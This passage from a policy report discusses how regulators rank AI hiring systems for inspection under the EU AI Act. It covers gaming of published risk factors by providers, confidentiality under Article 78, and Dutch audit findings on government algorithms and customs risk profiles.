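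If inspectors record their judgments before seeing the risk scores, the authority can also measure how much they defer to the scores. Suppose an inspector's judgment differs from the ranking on 40 of 400 systems. If she keeps her original view in 18 of those cases after seeing the scores, her review is probably having an effect. If she keeps it in only one, either the ranking is based on much better information than she has or she has stopped relying on her own judgment. To help determine which, the authority could inspect a few systems that she originally wanted to visit and a few that the ranking placed higher, and compare the results.

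Other precautions take little effort. The authority can show reviewers which complaints or missing documents raised a score. It can occasionally insert a file with a deliberately wrong score to see whether reviewers notice, provided it removes the file before anyone acts on it. It should also require a written reason for following the ranking as well as for departing from it, because a busy official will find it easier to agree if only departures need a reason.

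### Answering for the systems nobody inspected

Nearly all the rights described so far belong to providers. A company that an authority wrongly targets knows it and may have a lawyer who can object, but people harmed by a dangerous system usually do not know that the authority chose to leave it on the market. An official who wants to avoid trouble may therefore prefer to inspect too little.

In the running example, 40 systems are seriously defective, and inspections based on the ranking find six of them in the first year. If each of the other 34 deprives 200 applicants a year of an interview, 6,800 interviews are lost, while 14 providers without serious defects bear the cost of an inspection. These harms have no common unit, but the authority can at least compare them openly. One more inspection costs the authority and the provider a total of €40,000. If the system has a 10% chance of being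 defective, the inspection saves an average of 20 interviews a year, at €2,000 each in the first year. The authority's leadership can then say whether saving an interview is worth that much.

Job applicants have few ways to force an inspection. Someone who complains under the AI Act has no right to a decision from the authority. From December 2027, an applicant who believes a high-risk system contributed to a decision that seriously harmed her can ask the employer to explain the system's role. The explanation may help her challenge the employer, but the authority still does not have to examine the product.

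Because a CV sorter processes personal data, the applicant can also complain to the data protection authority under data protection law. In one of its 2023 SCHUFA judgments, the Court of Justice held that courts must fully review that authority's decisions on complaints. If a different body supervises the sorter under the AI Act, the two bodies should tell each other about such complaints.

An authority can also hold itself accountable for the systems it does not inspect. If a system attracts several independent complaints but still ranks 350th, a named official should record why no inspection follows and set a date to review the decision. When a serious incident later involves a product that nobody inspected, the authority should check its file to establish what it knew at the time. It may have had no information, in which case it needs better sources, or it may have held two complaints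 and an unanswered letter for a year without their affecting the system's ranking.

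## Publishing the method and reviewing the regulator

An authority that ranks AI systems for inspection can disclose that its tool exists, which factors it uses and for what purpose, how much weight each factor carries, and where named systems rank. Each disclosure affects several groups:

| Disclosure | Job applicants | The provider concerned | Its competitors | The regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
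| The tool exists | Can ask how it works | Knows that a tool may have selected it | Little effect | Little cost |
| Factors and purpose | Can point out harms the factors miss | Can correct wrong data and fix known faults | Learn the same as everyone else | Some providers may manipulate the factors |
| Exact weights | Little direct use, but researchers can test the tool | Can calculate its own score | Can estimate its score from public data | Manipulation becomes easier |
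| Results for named systems | May learn that an employer uses a suspect product | May lose customers over an unproven suspicion | Can use its score in their sales talks | Reveals whom it is likely to inspect |

Hiding a tool's existence is hard to justify, because nobody can ask a court or parliament to examine a tool they have never heard of, and providers gain little from learning that the authority uses one.

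The case against publishing named results is much stronger, at least before an inspection. In the running example, about 14 of the top 20 providers would have no serious defect, but if the authority published the list, their rivals could show it to customers. A low rank could also mislead people, because a provider might advertise that the authority had ranked its CV sorter 350th out of 400 when the authority merely had little information about it. Once an inspection has confirmed a serious fault, employers need the product's name so they can stop using it, and the provider has had a chance to dispute the evidence.

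Dutch Customs has disclosed part of a comparable tool. The tool uses risk profiles to choose which shipments to check for military goods and for goods with both civilian and military uses. The Algorithm Register's *Detect risks in customs declarations for compliance with authorisation requirement* gives the tool's purpose, its legal basis and the kinds of data it uses, such as weight, type of goods and consignee. It also gives one sample rule, under which an official checks the declaration by hand if a shipment has an abnormal weight. The entry leaves out the actual profiles, so a trader can learn only roughly how Customs selects shipments. It also contains no inspection results, and the field for an impact assessment is blank, so a trader cannot tell from the entry whether the selection works.

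### The argument from gaming

Regulators' main argument for secrecy has three premises:

1. If the authority publishes its factors, providers will learn what raises their scores.
2. Providers can change those factors cheaply.
3. They will do so without making their systems safer.

If all three are true, publication makes the ranking worse and does nothing for applicants.

Even if the authority keeps its method secret, providers will learn some of the factors, because EU law lists five that the authority must consider. Secrecy tends to favour large firms, because they can learn more by comparing which of their products attract inspections in different countries, something a start-up with one product cannot do.

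The other two premises are true of some factors and false of others:

| Factor | Cost of changing it | Effect on applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the documentation | A few hours of writing | None |
| Provider's claim that its system is not high-risk | Almost none | Harmful if the claim is false |
| Number of incidents the provider reports | Almost none, if it stops reporting | Harmful, because faults stay hidden |
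| A known fault that the provider has not corrected | Possibly months of work | Fewer unfair rejections |
| Number of applications processed | Lost sales | Fewer people exposed to any fault |

Suppose 40 of the 400 systems are seriously defective, and the authority flags every system whose documentation does not describe a bias test. It flags 90 systems, 30 of them defective, so its precision is 33%. After it publishes this factor, the providers of 24 of the defective systems and 12 of the others add a paragraph describing a bias test. The authority now flags 54 systems, 6 of them defective, although all 40 defective systems are still on the market. Its precision has fallen to 11%, barely above the 10% expected from a random draw.

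Suppose the authority instead flags products with a fault that customers have reported and the provider has not corrected, and that these again include 30 seriously defective products and 60 with minor faults. The same numbers of providers respond, but this time they have to correct the fault. Precision again falls to 11%, yet only 16 seriously defective products remain. An authority that judged publication by precision alone would conclude that it had failed equally in both cases. It would need several years of random inspections to discover that the market had become safer in the second case.

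The evidence on how companies respond is mixed. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and reduce pollution only during the test, which it could do because the test followed a fixed, public procedure. But the OSHA study described earlier found no sign that employers under-reported injuries to stay off a list whose cut-offs usually changed each year.

Chicago published the code of its restaurant inspection model. Its experience is weak evidence about whether publishing a model leads to gaming, since a restaurant that lowered its score would only delay its inspection. Publication had a clear benefit, because it let Kannan and colleagues discover how much a restaurant's score depended on its last inspector.

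Organisations may also have a motive to manipulate their own classification. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) reported that Dutch government bodies rated 30 of their AI systems as high-risk in 2024, and warned that they had an incentive to avoid that rating because the AI Act attaches strict requirements to it. This does not prove that any of them misclassified a system, but an authority would be unwise to lower a provider's score just because it claims an exemption.

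Customs authorities have a stronger case than AI regulators for keeping their risk assessment methods secret. If a smuggler avoids one check, customs may have no later chance to find the goods, whereas a CV sorter stays on the market, where the regulator can test it later. US tax law lets the Internal Revenue Service withhold its standards for choosing which tax returns to examine if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement, and the same condition would suit AI regulators.

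An AI authority could reasonably publish its risk assessment tool's purpose, main factors and their rough order of importance. It could withhold the exact weights, its test applications and any factor that providers can easily fake. It could also publish old weights after replacing them, which would let researchers check past rankings without helping anyone manipulate current ones.

### What Article 78 allows

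Article 78 of the AI Act limits what an authority may reveal about the companies it supervises. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act must respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain in their work. They must protect, in particular:

- trade secrets and intellectual property, including source code;
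- the effectiveness of inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

The protection of trade secrets has exceptions under a 2016 EU directive, for example for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

Article 78 concerns information that an authority obtains. An authority does not obtain the weights or precision of its own risk assessment tool from a provider, so on a literal reading the article gives it little reason to withhold them. The authority could still argue that publishing the weights would make inspections less effective, and national freedom-of-information law may then determine whether it can withhold them.

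Even totals can reveal confidential information about a company. If a country has only three video-interview tools and the authority reports that two of them failed a bias test, people in the industry may guess which two. The authority can avoid this by combining small categories.

The AI Act gives independent researchers no right to see an authority's files, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a way to get data from very large platforms. An AI authority could hire researchers to examine its tool, but Article 78 would probably bind them, so they could publish only what the authority itself could. The authority could also give outsiders its data with company names removed, provided nobody could identify the companies from the remaining details.

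Authorities can share much more with each other. Article 78 does not affect the exchange of information and warnings between member states. If an authority finds that a CV sorter breaks the rules and the problem extends beyond its country, the authority must send its results to the Commission and the other member states. Sharing confidential files with a regulator outside the EU, such as one in the United States, requires an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

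Stricter rules apply to certain systems that police, border and asylum authorities use. Before disclosing information that would endanger security, an authority must consult the authority that supplied it and the user of the system. When police, border or asylum authorities develop these systems themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the appropriate security clearance may see it.

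The duty to delete data could also hinder later reviews. An auditor in 2031 will not be able to find out why a system ranked 350th in 2028 if the authority has deleted everything. The authority should therefore keep a short record of each ranking, listing the version of the tool, the value of each factor and the reason for the final choice. It can do this without keeping any source code or applicants' CVs.

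### Who can examine the tool

Courts can cancel an unlawful decision, and in the SyRI case a court found the legislation behind a whole system unlawful. But courts act only when someone sues, and a provider or applicant who has never heard of a tool is unlikely to sue over it.

Other member states and the Commission can object when an authority restricts a product because the provider has not corrected it. They have three months to do so, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified, and the country must withdraw it if it was not. The procedure does not cover an authority's failure to inspect a dangerous product.

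Data protection authorities can examine tools that process personal data. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that in 2024 the Dutch authority called a student grant agency's fraud algorithm discriminatory. But a tool that ranks companies may contain little personal data. In some countries the data protection authority will also supervise AI systems, so someone else would have to review its ranking.

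Equality bodies might notice from the files they request that none of the authority's factors concerns applicants with disabilities, for example. They too must keep what they receive confidential, so they may be able to tell the authority about a problem but not the public.

Journalists can review a regulator without being invited, but they may have to wait for the documents. The Dutch investigative programme Argos requested documents about the algorithms of the tax and benefits authorities. The finance ministry released a first part in October 2022 and another 14 documents the following year, according to VATupdate's *Documents on the use and operation of the tax and customs administration* (2023).

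Government inspectorates can look at how an organisation uses its tools. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported on a justice ministry inspection of tools that estimate whether prisoners will reoffend.

Parliaments can demand answers from ministers, but their members rarely have the time or expertise to examine a model. They can get help from an audit office, which can inspect confidential material and choose its own subjects. In June 2026, for instance, a Dutch parliamentary committee questioned the Court of Audit about iTrechter, a police profiling tool. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the police had neither taken measures against indirect discrimination nor carried out a data protection impact assessment. For about half of the profiles the auditors examined, the police had not explicitly justified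 their need for the personal data.

### The Dutch audits

The Netherlands Court of Audit began this work with a study of how the government used algorithms. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) reports that the auditors could analyse the algorithms they selected, which "were not black boxes". The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors developed one in consultation with public bodies. The set covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics.

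In 2022 they applied it to nine algorithms. Three met all the basic requirements: one that matches traffic fines to number plates, one that checks benefit payments and one that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive. The other six did not, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The main failings were:

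- **Access.** Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.
- **Outsourcing.** Two organisations had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of them could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly.
- **Bias.** The police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely.

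The Netherlands Court of Audit chose the nine algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) partly for their risk and their impact on people, so the results do not mean that two-thirds of all government algorithms fail. The auditors warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one for personal care budget applications, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

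The Court has since examined three algorithms a year in its annual audit, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In a separate count in 2024, the Court found 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, 120 of them in regular use. Auditing those 120 at three a year would take 40 years, so the Court has to choose which systems to examine, much as the regulators it reviews do.

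The basic requirements mostly concern safeguards. An algorithm can have secure access, clear responsibilities and regular bias checks and still select the wrong cases. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp (XVII)* (2026) gives the results of the audit most relevant to an AI regulator, which also examined whether the customs profiles described above selected the right cases.

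Customs uses thousands of profiles, which are fairly simple rules that do not learn from data. Hundreds of them are for military and dual-use goods. The auditors examined a few profiles and found that some had produced no hits or only one in 2024. Another had the wrong settings, so all but one of its hits were incorrect, and the check that followed the correct hit found nothing. One profile had 31 hits, some of which Customs considered justified.

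A profile with no hits may still be useful, since it may target a rare but very dangerous shipment. But Customs could not show which profiles were worth keeping, even though it carried out 500 more checks in 2024 than it had agreed with the foreign ministry. Its evaluations counted hits and checks but left out what inspectors had found, which its own procedures required it to consider. An AI authority could easily make the same mistake by reporting how many CV sorters it inspected but not how many were defective.

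In July 2026 the finance minister announced quality targets for Customs' risk profiles and firmer control over evaluations, with completion in 2027 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Beantwoording vragen naar aanleiding van het verslag van de rapporteurs*, 2026). On 31 August the state secretary wrote that Customs already used inspection results to improve its profiles, but gave parliament the details only in confidence because publication could harm the state (Ministerie van Financiën, *Verzending vertrouwelijke brief over risicoprofielen Douane*, 2026). The auditors had seen no such use in the evaluations they examined. The practice may have changed since then, or it may differ between profiles, but the public cannot tell which.

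The audit report also weakens the case for that much secrecy. The auditors withheld the content of the profiles for security reasons but disclosed the number of hits, the faulty setting and the fact that evaluations were missing, none of which would help a smuggler much.

### What a public report should contain

An AI authority could likewise publish its tool's results while keeping the weights secret. Suppose the authority in the running example selects 16 systems a year from its ranking and 4 at random. After three years, its report might contain these invented figures:

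| Item | Result for 2028–2030 |
|---|---|
| Random share | 12 of 60 inspections (20%) |
| Precision of the ranking | 14 of 48 systems seriously defective (29%, 95% interval 17–44%) |
| Result of the random draw | 1 of 12 systems seriously defective (8%, 95% interval 0.2–38%) |
| Known misses | 3 serious defects in systems ranked below 200th: 1 from the random draw, 2 from incident reports |
| Complaints about the tool | 9 from providers, 4 of them justified; 5 from applicants' organisations about systems left uninspected |
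| Changes made | Stopped scoring the wording of documentation after many providers copied the same template; corrected 6 records linked to the wrong company |

The intervals overlap, and 12 random inspections are too few to establish that the ranking was more than three times as good as chance. Reporting 29% and 8% without the intervals could lead readers to conclude that it was.

The authority also has to define a serious defect in advance and stick to the definition. Otherwise, if another 20 of the 48 systems had only incomplete paperwork, it could count them as hits and report a precision of 71% (34 of 48). An audit office could check for this by reading a sample of the inspection files.

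The number of known misses is a minimum, because it excludes undiscovered defects. An authority that looks harder will report more misses, so a parliament that criticised every increase would discourage it from looking.

Publishing the share of inspections chosen at random has a small drawback. A provider confident of a low rank could work out that its chance of inspection is only about 1% each year (4 in 384). But it could already guess from the total of 20 inspections that its chance was low, and a provider that knows some inspections are random cannot be sure of avoiding one.

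Public reporting appears to be uncommon in financial supervision. In an opinion article, *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems*, Resch cites the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, which found that 5% of authorities publish transparency reports on how AI affects their supervisory decisions. The report also found that 6% carry out regular ethical audits and 37% have no formal governance or ethical framework for AI in supervision. The 5% figure does not indicate how many of the transparency reports include precision or known misses.

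Of the inspectorates described earlier, Chicago's comes close to this standard, because outsiders could recalculate its simulation results and look for faults the city had missed. An AI authority could not release its data as freely, because a file on a CV sorter contains far more trade secrets than a restaurant's inspection record. But Article 78 would not prevent the authority from publishing a table like the one above.
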